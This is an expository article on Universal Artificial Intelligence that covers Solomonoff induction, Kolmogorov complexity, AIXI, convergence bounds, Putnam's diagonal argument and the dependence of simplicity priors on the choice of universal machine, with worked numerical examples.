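# Universal Artificial Intelligence: Solomonoff Induction, AIXI and the Universal Intelligence Measure

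## Agents, programs and the aim of a universal theory

Universal Artificial Intelligence is a mathematical theory of the best possible general agent, one that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and has unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. It combines a theory of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff began publishing in 1960, with the standard mathematics of planning for reward. The resulting agent, AIXI, is completely specified. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the theory to define a score for the intelligence of any agent. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly.

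In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) deliberately assumed a computer without limits. Such a computer makes perfect chess trivial, since it can search every line of play to the end, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has stated those tasks precisely enough to define what the search should look for. On this view, the field lacked a definition of its problem, and AIXI is a candidate. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) observes that most AI research works upward from particular algorithms. A top-down theory instead starts from a general principle and looks for workable approximations afterwards. The paper describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

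The approach rests on the large assumption that maximising reward covers what people mean by intelligence. Hutter argues that most known facets of intelligence, perhaps all, can be expressed as maximising some utility function, and the 2012 survey goes through a list of them. Planning is built into AIXI, but Hutter expected creativity and logical reasoning to emerge from the pursuit of reward. He acknowledged that most such claims had yet to be proved.

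### Actions, observations and rewards

The theory treats every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. For a robot, the action might be a motor command and the observation a camera image. For a chess program, the action is a move, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

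The *history* is the full record so far, $a_1o_1r_1\ldots a_{k-1}o_{k-1}r_{k-1}$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or its probability, from the history. An *environment* $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history and the chosen action. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter's framework does not assume this, so an event in the first cycle may determine the reward in the millionth.

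The *value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward to expect from it over a lifetime of $m$ cycles:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_m\,]$$

Suppose an agent has a box with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 at every press. The right button gives nothing the first time and 1 at every later press. Over two cycles, always pressing left has value 1.2 and always pressing right has value 1. Over five cycles the values are 3 and 4, so the better choice depends on the number of cycles. Hutter makes the same point with a series of chess games in which reward comes only at the end of each game. An agent that maximises just the next reward plays terribly, and would still play badly if it received points for captured pieces. The lifetime $m$ is finite because an endless sum of rewards may have no limit. Other versions of the theory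 use an infinite lifetime and discount later rewards by multiplying them by shrinking factors.

If the agent knows $\mu$ and the sets of actions and observations are finite, the agent has only finitely many possible behaviours over $m$ cycles, so a computer can check them all. Hutter considered this case unremarkable. The interesting case is when the agent does not know which environment it faces.

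### Bayes' rule and the choice of prior

An agent in that position can keep a list of candidate hypotheses $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ and give each a weight $w_i$. The weights it holds before seeing any data are its *prior*. After seeing data, it revises them by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to those data and rescaling so that the weights again sum to one.

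Suppose the data are bits and the list has two entries, "always 1" with weight 1/4 and "fair coin" with weight 3/4. The first three bits are all 1. This outcome has probability 1 under "always 1" and 1/8 under "fair coin", so multiplying by the weights gives 1/4 and 3/32. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new weights of 8/11 and 3/11. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is now $8/11 + (3/11)(1/2) = 19/22$, or about 86 per cent. The weighted average $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ is called a *mixture*, and it is itself a single predictor.

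Bayes' rule does not determine the starting weights of 1/4 and 3/4. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the prevailing view among Bayesian philosophers that rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes' rule but leaves the prior open. On this view, every prior carries assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. A prior fails worst when it leaves out the true hypothesis. If "always 1" had started with weight zero, no run of ones, however long, could have raised it. Many theorems about Bayesian agents depend on the true environment having positive prior weight, a condition called *grain of truth*. Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express and setting each hypothesis's weight by the length of its program.

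### Programs and their lengths

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to read and write on. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine halts with the right answer for every input. A *universal* Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. An everyday programming language could do the same with unlimited memory. The set of hypotheses that a program can express is therefore well defined, and it is countable because each program is a finite string of symbols.

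Some properties of this collection cannot be computed. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. If such a decider existed, one could write a program that applies the decider to its own text and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. For Solomonoff's scheme, this means that no procedure can exclude in advance all the programs that will run forever without producing output. Some incomputable quantities can still be approximated. A number is *lower semicomputable* if a program can print a rising series of estimates that converges on it, though without indicating how close the estimates are. It is *limit-computable* if the estimates converge but may rise and fall on the way.

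The natural weight for a program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, the chance that $n$ coin flips produce it. But there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so the weights for each length add up to 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) list this among the difficulties of Solomonoff's first report, which worked around it with an extra factor that shrinks for longer strings.

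The usual fix today is to admit only *self-delimiting* programs. The machine can tell from the bits where such a program ends, so no program is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 qualifies, and its weights sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The string 01 could not be added, because the machine would have stopped reading after the 0. A program's weight is the probability that a sequence of coin flips starts with it, and no sequence can start with two programs from the set, so the weights never total more than one. For infinite sequences, the theory uses *monotone* machines, which write output piece by piece as they read and never erase a symbol. Solomonoff's universal prior, $M(x)$, is the probability that a universal monotone machine fed coin flips writes something beginning with $x$.

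*Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$. The million-bit alternating string 010101… has a program that amounts to "print 01 half a million times". Writing the number half a million takes about 19 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends, and the instructions add a fixed amount that depends on the machine. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that quotes it in full, because there are too few short programs. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, so less than a fraction $2^{-c}$ of the strings can have such a program. With $c = 20$, that is fewer than one string in a million. A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first million binary digits of π look like coin flips, but a short program calculates them.

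No program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that has no program under a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can compute upper bounds on $K(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has produced $x$ so far, but in general nobody can tell whether a shorter one will produce it later.

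### Prediction as compression

Program length also gives a scale for judging predictors. The *log loss* of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome predicted with probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, about 0.014 bits for 0.99, and about 6.6 bits for 0.01. Probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their log losses add, and the total over a sequence is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor assigned to the whole sequence.

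A sender and a receiver who share a predictor can encode a sequence in about as many bits as the predictor's cumulative log loss, by giving short codewords to likely continuations and long ones to unlikely continuations. Predicting a sequence well is therefore equivalent to compressing it well.

A mixture gives any sequence at least $w_i$ times the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives it, so its loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits. The two-hypothesis mixture gave the sequence 111 a probability of 11/32, which is a loss of 1.54 bits, compared with 3 bits for the fair coin alone and none for "always 1". The mixture lost 1.54 bits more than "always 1" because the right hypothesis was not known in advance. Since "always 1" has a weight of 1/4, this difference can never exceed 2 bits, however long the sequence.

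### From Solomonoff to the present

Solomonoff studied physics in Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. Gács and Vitányi recount that John McCarthy told him there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding the input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues is not a problem of that form. His 1960 report gave high prior probability to sequences with short programs. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) set out several versions of the idea and acknowledged that the paper had few rigorous results. Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the same notion of complexity independently in 1963–64, through his interest in randomness and information, and Gregory Chaitin was a third inventor.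 Around 1970 Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the universal prior rigorous by allowing *semimeasures*, probability assignments whose total may be less than one because some programs stop producing output. Solomonoff disliked the missing probability and continued to argue for rescaling the assignments to sum to one. But according to the *Abstracts of Selected Publications* on his website, he used an inequality of Levin's in 1978 to bound the total error of universal prediction.

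In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that chooses actions and receives rewards, and he followed this with a book in 2005. Legg and Hutter published their intelligence measure in 2007. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), a 500-page textbook, covers the prerequisites at a gentler pace and includes two decades of later results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hutter's framework to define an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

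### An ideal that no machine can reach

The textbook calls AIXI the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence, and says the "big crux" is that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. A better definition would not remove this obstacle. Sterkenburg gives a short version of a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable sequence must therefore be incomputable.

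The central question about the theory is which results about an agent that nobody can run also hold for agents that people can build. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats Solomonoff induction as an idealisation of learning with unbounded computation. Sterkenburg doubts that this ideal offers much guidance, because any working method counts as an approximation to it under some choice of universal machine and finite limits.

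Some of the mathematics carries over to mixtures that a computer can run. The bound of $-\log_2 w_i$ bits holds for any mixture, even one with only two hypotheses. Gács and Vitányi note that Solomonoff's convergence theorem needs only that the mixture dominate each hypothesis, meaning that it always gives a sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it. A computable mixture therefore keeps these guarantees for the hypotheses it includes, but by Putnam's argument there will always be computable sequences that it fails to learn.

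## How Solomonoff induction predicts

Solomonoff's mixture takes in every computable source of data, at the price that no computer can calculate its predictions exactly.

### The chance that a random program prints x

The universal prior $M(x)$, the chance that a universal monotone machine $U$ fed coin flips prints something beginning with $x$, is a sum over programs:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

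Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and $U(p)=x*$ means that $U$ prints $x$, and possibly more, when it runs $p$. The sum covers only *minimal* programs, which end at the last bit $U$ has read when it finishes printing $x$. Otherwise the sum would include both a program and its extensions, and so count the same coin flips more than once.

Any monotone machine, universal or not, turns coin flips into probabilities in this way. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) compares two simple machines. One copies its input to its output, so it gives each string of $n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$, as a fair coin does. The other prints zeros whatever it reads, so it gives a string of $n$ zeros probability 1. A universal machine can imitate either one by first reading a description of it.

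To predict the next bit $b$ after seeing $x$, one divides:

$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

The result is the share of $M(x)$ that comes from programs that print $b$ next. The shares for 0 and 1 add up to less than one because some programs print $x$ and then halt, or run forever without printing another symbol. These programs count towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so $M$ is a semimeasure and not an ordinary probability distribution.

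*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives a lower bound on the missing share. For any program whose output begins with $x$, another program can run it until $\ell(x)$ symbols have appeared and then stop. The second program is longer only by a fixed stopping routine and a description of the number $\ell(x)$, so the missing share of $M(x)$ is at least $c\,2^{-K(\ell(x))}$ for some constant $c > 0$. The share is therefore never zero, although the lower bound is tiny for long strings.

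### The same prior as a mixture

A universal machine first reads a code $I(i)$, which names one monotone machine $T_i$ from a list of all of them, and then behaves like $T_i$ on the rest of its input. Every program that prints anything thus consists of a code followed by an input for the machine it names. Grouping the programs by their codes splits the sum:

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,P_i(x)$$

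where $P_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, reading coin flips, prints something beginning with $x$. This is a mixture. Its weights total at most one because the codes are self-delimiting.

A standard result, which Wood and colleagues restate with a small correction, identifies the hypotheses $P_i$. Leaving aside the empty string, they are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. They include every computable probability distribution, from a coin that lands heads one time in three to a detailed simulation of the weather with random disturbances. The usual way to write the mixture gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$:

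$$M(x)\approx\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The two sides agree up to a constant factor, meaning that each is always at least some fixed multiple of the other.

Wood and colleagues proved that every $M$ exactly equals some mixture of all these semimeasures, and that every such mixture with positive, lower semicomputable weights is the $M$ of some universal machine. They also showed that a semimeasure can do as well as $M$, to within a constant factor, without being the $M$ of any machine. To construct one, they took a semimeasure that does as well as $M$ and changed its first step so that 0 and 1 each get probability exactly 1/2. These probabilities sum to 1, whereas in a true $M$ they always sum to less than 1.

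It is less obvious how programs represent random sources than how they represent fixed sequences. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) distinguish programs that specify their output completely from *samplers*, which read their code and then keep reading the input tape as a supply of random bits. "Fair coin" is a sampler with a very short code. To print ten particular bits, it must also read the right ten random bits from the tape, so the whole program is ten bits longer than the code.

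### One update in full

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101, and consider just three hypotheses. The lengths are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Probability of the data | Product | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 8 bits | $2^{-8}$ | 1 | $2^{-8}$ | 4096 |
| Fair coin | 5 bits | $2^{-5}$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-15}$ | 32 |
| These ten bits, then ones | 20 bits | $2^{-20}$ | 1 | $2^{-20}$ | 1 |

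The relative weights total 4129. "Repeat 01" predicts a 0 next with probability 1, "fair coin" with probability 1/2, and "these ten bits, then ones" with probability 0. The mixture's probability for 0 is therefore $(4096+16)/4129$, or about 0.996.

Before any data arrived, "fair coin" had eight times the weight of "repeat 01" because its program is three bits shorter. Each bit that fits the alternation halves the coin's relative weight, so the two hypotheses had equal weight after three bits, and after ten "repeat 01" leads by 128 to 1. "Repeat 01" still outweighs "these ten bits, then ones" by 4096 to 1, the ratio set by their program lengths, because both hypotheses fit the data perfectly.

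The eleventh bit separates them. If it is a 0, the weights become 4096 : 16 : 0, and the mixture assigns probability 0.998 to a 1 next. If it is a 1, "repeat 01" is ruled out and the other two have weights in the ratio 16 : 1. The mixture then assigns probability 9/17, or about 0.53, to another 1, so one unexpected bit has moved its predictions from near certainty to almost even odds.

The full sum includes infinitely many other programs, including one that prints these ten bits and stops. If that program were 18 bits long, its relative weight would be 4 and the total would rise to 4133. The probabilities of 0 and 1 would then be 4112/4133 and 17/4133, which add up to 0.999. Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that a prior rescaled to sum to one, as Solomonoff preferred, keeps the property the convergence proof needs but can no longer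 be approximated from below.

### From dominance to a bound on total error

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that generates the data, and suppose only that it is computable. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) does not require the symbols to be independent or the source to behave the same way at all times. The proof that $M$ learns to predict such a source has four steps.

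**Dominance.** Since $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, every string $x$ satisfies

$$M(x)\;\ge\;c\,2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

The constant $c$ depends on the universal machine but not on $x$ or $\mu$.

**Bounded extra log loss.** Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)+\log_2(1/c)$$

The left side is the total log loss of $M$ on $x$, and $-\log_2\mu(x)$ is the loss of a forecaster who knew $\mu$ from the beginning. On every sequence, however long, the forecaster's advantage is at most $K(\mu)$ bits plus a constant. Specialised predictors can still have lower loss than $M$ on the sequences that suit them. For example, a machine that always prints zeros has no loss on a run of zeros, while $M$ has some. Young shows that such a machine's advantage is always smaller than the length of the code that makes $U$ imitate it.

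**One step at a time.** Log losses add, so the total extra loss is the sum of the extra losses at each step. On average over data from $\mu$, and measured with natural logarithms, the extra loss at step $t$ is

$$d_t=\sum_a \mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{M(a\mid x_{<t})}$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step $t$. This quantity, the *relative entropy*, is never negative, because on average nobody can beat the true probabilities. Later gains therefore cannot offset earlier losses, and the expected values of all the $d_t$ together come to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. The factor $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts bits to natural units.

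**From log loss to squared error.** Relative entropy is always at least as large as the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, summed over the symbols. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.5 and the predictor says 0.6, the squared differences add up to 0.0200 and the relative entropy is 0.0204. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use the same inequality for whole sequences. Putting the steps together gives the convergence theorem:

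$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

Here $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. Some statements of the theorem, including the one in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, have half this bound because they count the error on only one of the two symbols. When the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one, the errors on the two symbols are equal in size.

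An infinite series can have a finite total only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions of $M$ approach those of $\mu$ with probability 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the stronger result that the predictions converge for the entire future of the sequence, not just for the next symbol.

If the source is a fixed sequence $\alpha$ with no randomness, the proof fits on one line, as in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*:

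$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-M(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\big)\;\le\;-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln M(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\;=\;-\ln M(\alpha_{1:\infty})\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

This bound applies to the errors themselves rather than their squares, which makes it stronger, because squaring a number between zero and one makes it smaller. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the error at step $t$ is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

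### A source of 100 bits

If the shortest program for the source is 100 bits long, the expected total of the squared errors over all time is at most about 69.3, ignoring a constant that depends on the programming language. A step at which $M$ is wrong by 0.1 about the next bit adds 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of steps with an error that large is at most about 3,470. By a general inequality that Hutter uses, the probability that the actual number exceeds ten times this figure is below 10 per cent. Hutter reports a much sharper result for another measure of error, based on the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that its total exceeds the 69.3 bound by more than 20 is below $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

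For a fixed sequence generated by a 100-bit program, a predictor that always guesses the bit $M$ favours makes at most 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at least one bit of log loss, because $M$ gave the right bit a probability of at most 1/2, and the total loss cannot exceed the length of the program. A general formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program, or 139 in this case.

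With a noisy source, even a forecaster who knows $\mu$ makes mistakes, and the same work bounds how many more $M$ makes. If that forecaster makes $E$ errors on average, $M$ makes on average at most $K(\mu)\ln 4+\sqrt{2E\,K(\mu)\ln 16}$ more. For the 100-bit source, the bound is about 7,600 extra errors when $E$ is 100,000 and about 74,600 when $E$ is ten million. The bound grows with $E$, but as a share of $E$ it falls from 7.6 to 0.75 per cent.

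These guarantees are more useful the longer the data are compared with the program. A hundred mistakes in a million predictions is an excellent record. But if the shortest program for a source has a billion bits, the same argument permits a billion mistakes, so it does not rule out getting every one of the first billion predictions wrong.

### When the errors come, and what the predictor has understood

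The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose the true source prints 01 over and over for exactly a million bits and then prints ones forever, and that a 35-bit program describes it. The 8-bit program "repeat 01" fits the first million bits equally well, and its weight is $2^{27}$ times as large. $M$ therefore gives the change a probability of about 1 in 134 million, and when it comes, after a million correct predictions, $M$ loses about 27 bits in a single step. This loss is within the theorem's total bound of 35 bits.

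The same example shows that accurate prediction does not require a correct explanation. For a million steps, a false program has almost all the weight, and the predictions are nearly perfect. Hutter treats this as a feature of the approach, which predicts directly from data without having to choose one model as the right one. If two programs will always make identical predictions, the ratio of their weights never changes, so no amount of data can decide between the mechanisms they describe.

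Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions. A fair coin could land heads forever, though the probability is zero. On that sequence, the probability $M$ assigns to heads would approach 1, while the true probability would remain one half.

All these results assume that the true source is in the mixture. Hutter gives an example where it is not: the mixture contains only two biased coins, which land 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4, and the data are 010101…. After every complete pair of bits, the two coins have equal weight again, so the mixture's probability for the correct next bit alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 forever. $M$, which lacks only incomputable sources, predicts these data well because it also contains "repeat 01".

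The extra loss can be small even when the true probabilities are not computable. Consider a coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate. Troiani and Murfet show that, under mild technical conditions, the log loss of $M$ exceeds that of any computable Bayesian model by at most a constant. One such model is a mixture over all biases in a range. In ordinary cases, the extra loss of such a model, compared with predicting from the true probabilities, grows by half the logarithm of the number of observations for each adjustable parameter. The coin has one parameter, so the extra loss of $M$ is at most about 10 bits after a million tosses, plus a constant. The total extra loss keeps growing, but the extra loss per toss shrinks towards zero.

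### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam aimed his 1963 argument at Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Putnam wanted a universal method to eventually pick up every computable pattern and to be computable itself. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

He defeats a computable predictor by choosing, at every step, a bit to which it gives probability at most 1/2. For example, after $n$ bits, of which $n_1$ were ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 the probability $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. At the start this is 1/2, and we break the tie by choosing 0. The rule now gives a 1 probability 1/3, so we choose 1. The probabilities are equal again, so we choose 0, after which a 1 has probability 2/5 and we choose 1. Continuing this way produces the sequence 010101…, which defeats Laplace's rule.

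The rule loses at least one bit at every step of this sequence, so its total loss grows without limit, while a predictor built for the sequence loses nothing. No repair to the rule can fix this; for example, adding "repeat 01" produces another computable predictor, and the recipe then generates a different sequence on which that predictor fails.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that the program for the defeating sequence is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor's own program plus a fixed set of instructions. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have complexity of at least about $n$. The paper also shows that this relation does not hold for single sequences, since very simple predictors can succeed on some arbitrarily complex ones. For example, if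 a sequence begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no errors after the random bits.

Putnam's argument does not apply to $M$ because $M$ fails his second condition. One can define the sequence that defeats $M$, but it is incomputable, since a program that produced it would have to compute the predictions of $M$. The sequence therefore does not contradict the theorem. Allowing predictors more than ordinary computing power does not remove the difficulty. Hutter used the same kind of argument, with a device that solves the halting problem, to prove that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

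### Approximating M from below

Although $M$ is not computable, an algorithm can approximate it from below. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in every round. Whenever a program's output begins with $x$, the algorithm adds that program's weight to its estimate of $M(x)$, counting each minimal program once. The estimate never decreases and converges to $M(x)$, so $M$ is lower semicomputable. The estimate's accuracy at any stage is unknown, because a short program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps might still print $x$.

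This procedure depends on Levin's decision to admit semimeasures. A program can list all monotone machines by listing their finite tables of rules. No program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, because a computable mixture over that list would then learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible. Including machines that stop producing output makes the list possible, but it also means that the probabilities can sum to less than one. Some writers have interpreted the missing probability, for example as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a formal necessity and objects that, once computability has been given up, a plain mixture over the computable distributions would be just as reliable and would have no probability missing. The advantage of $M$ over that mixture is its rising approximation.

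The predictions themselves lack this advantage, because a prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give 0.03 for $M(x1)$ and 0.04 for $M(x)$, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.75. Programs found later that print $x$ and then 0 may raise the estimate of $M(x)$ to 0.06, which lowers the probability to 0.5. Others that print $x$ and then 1 may then raise the estimate of $M(x1)$ to 0.07 and that of $M(x)$ to 0.10, which raises the probability to 0.7. The estimates eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have.

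Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can approximate the predictions from below. If one existed, a program could print ones until the method confirmed that $M$ gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The method would always confirm this eventually, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable, so the probability $M$ gives to the next 1 converges to 1. The program would thus produce a computable sequence on which $M$ gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which the convergence theorem rules out.

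Anyone who wants to use $M$ must therefore decide when to stop the calculation and accept the current estimate. If they decide by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes from this that every computable approximation that is a probability distribution gives some computable sequence probability zero. A good approximation can still predict well on most of the sources it is likely to be used on, although Li and Teng find that a small average gap from the ideal can allow very large errors on complex sources.

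## Why prefer short programs, and in which language

The convergence theorem holds for any mixture that assigns the true source positive weight, so it is not a reason to give short programs more weight than long ones. But a learner must prefer some hypotheses to others, or it learns nothing. The *no-free-lunch theorems* make this precise.

### Nineteen inputs, three observations

Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function $f$ maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. We observe that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and we want to predict $f(0)$. Each of the other 16 inputs can have any of 19 outputs, so $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. Exactly $19^{15}$ of them give each possible value of $f(0)$, so counting functions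 doesn't favour any prediction.

Most people would guess $f(x)=x$ and predict 0. But consider the cubic

$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where we keep only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so the cubic fits equally well, and it predicts $f(0)=9$. Multiplying the product by each number from 0 to 18 gives 19 polynomials that fit, and every one of them predicts a different value for $f(0)$.

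Under statistical learning theory, one should choose from a small class of functions, because a large class probably contains something that fits the data by accident. There are only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but there are also only 361 functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, including the cubic above. Rejecting that class as contrived presupposes the preference that needs justifying. Low degree is also an unreliable guide, because the function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

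Changing the statistical method does not help. A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on every function ends with equal weight on every function that fits the data, so each value of $f(0)$ still has probability 1/19. A statistician could instead draw fitting functions at random and test each one on three new inputs. Finding one that passes takes 6,859 draws on average, and that function will predict the remaining 13 inputs no better than chance.

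### Learning the preference from past problems

Experience with past problems doesn't tell us which function to expect next if we count all possible series of problems equally. Suppose a learner has seen many such problems, each with its whole function revealed, and must predict the next function. There are $19^{19}$ possible functions. If we number them, the series of problems is itself an unknown function, from positions in the series to these numbers. The same count then applies, so among all the series that agree with the past problems, each function comes next equally often.

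Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to evolution. In their example, each creature in an infinite population is born with one function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day there is one input, and only creatures whose function returns that same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors fit the three observations. If every function was equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of them survives a new input on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Selection here is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to a uniform prior. Real evolution could do better because molecules form simple computing arrangements more often than complicated ones, so its starting population was not uniform.

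In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter reject the uniform starting point. They argue that after a lifetime of seeing only black ravens, nobody seriously thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. The world is full of structure, and every scientist relies on this. Solomonoff induction assumes only that there is some structure, not that it is of a particular type. They grant that defending induction by its past success is open to David Hume's eighteenth-century charge of circularity. They instead adopt *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, and assume that structured environments are more likely. From these assumptions, one can prove that learning works.

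That proof assumes the preference for simplicity. The ravens are also past experience, so using them to justify the assumption runs into the count over series of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point against a newer argument by Goldblum and colleagues that machine learning succeeds because real data and learning systems both tend towards low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why.

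### Translating between languages

Program length depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. In the language of $U$, one can write an interpreter for $V$, and placing it in front of any program for $V$ makes a program for $U$ with the same output. The same works in the other direction, so for every string $x$

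$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. The constant does not depend on $x$.

By dominance, the total log loss of the predictor based on $U$ on any sequence is at most $c$ bits higher than that of the predictor based on $V$, where $c$ is the same constant as before.

Suppose $c$ is 1,000 bits. Over a million predictions, the extra loss averages at most 0.001 bits each. Over 100 predictions, the bound is 10 bits each, which rules out almost nothing, since a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome loses only 1 bit per prediction.

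Much smaller differences can reverse a prediction. Suppose the data are 100 zeros, and two hypotheses fit them: "zeros forever" and "100 zeros, then ones". If their programs are 10 and 40 bits long in one language, the odds are about a billion to one that the next bit is 0. If another language swaps the lengths, the same odds favour a 1. When a 0 arrives, the second predictor rules out its most probable hypothesis, but it may have others in which the ones start a little later. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its log loss, so a constant of 1,000 bits leaves room for about 1,000 wrong guesses on a sequence that the first predictor predicts well. These would hardly matter among a million predictions, but they could ruin a study with 1,000 observations.

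The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem informally in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the next one should be green by the first description and blue by the second. Sven Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two short Python programs. Printing zeros forever takes two lines, and printing ten zeros followed by ones takes several more. But another language could have the switch from zeros to ones as a basic instruction. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome", and the definition of a universal machine does not exclude them.

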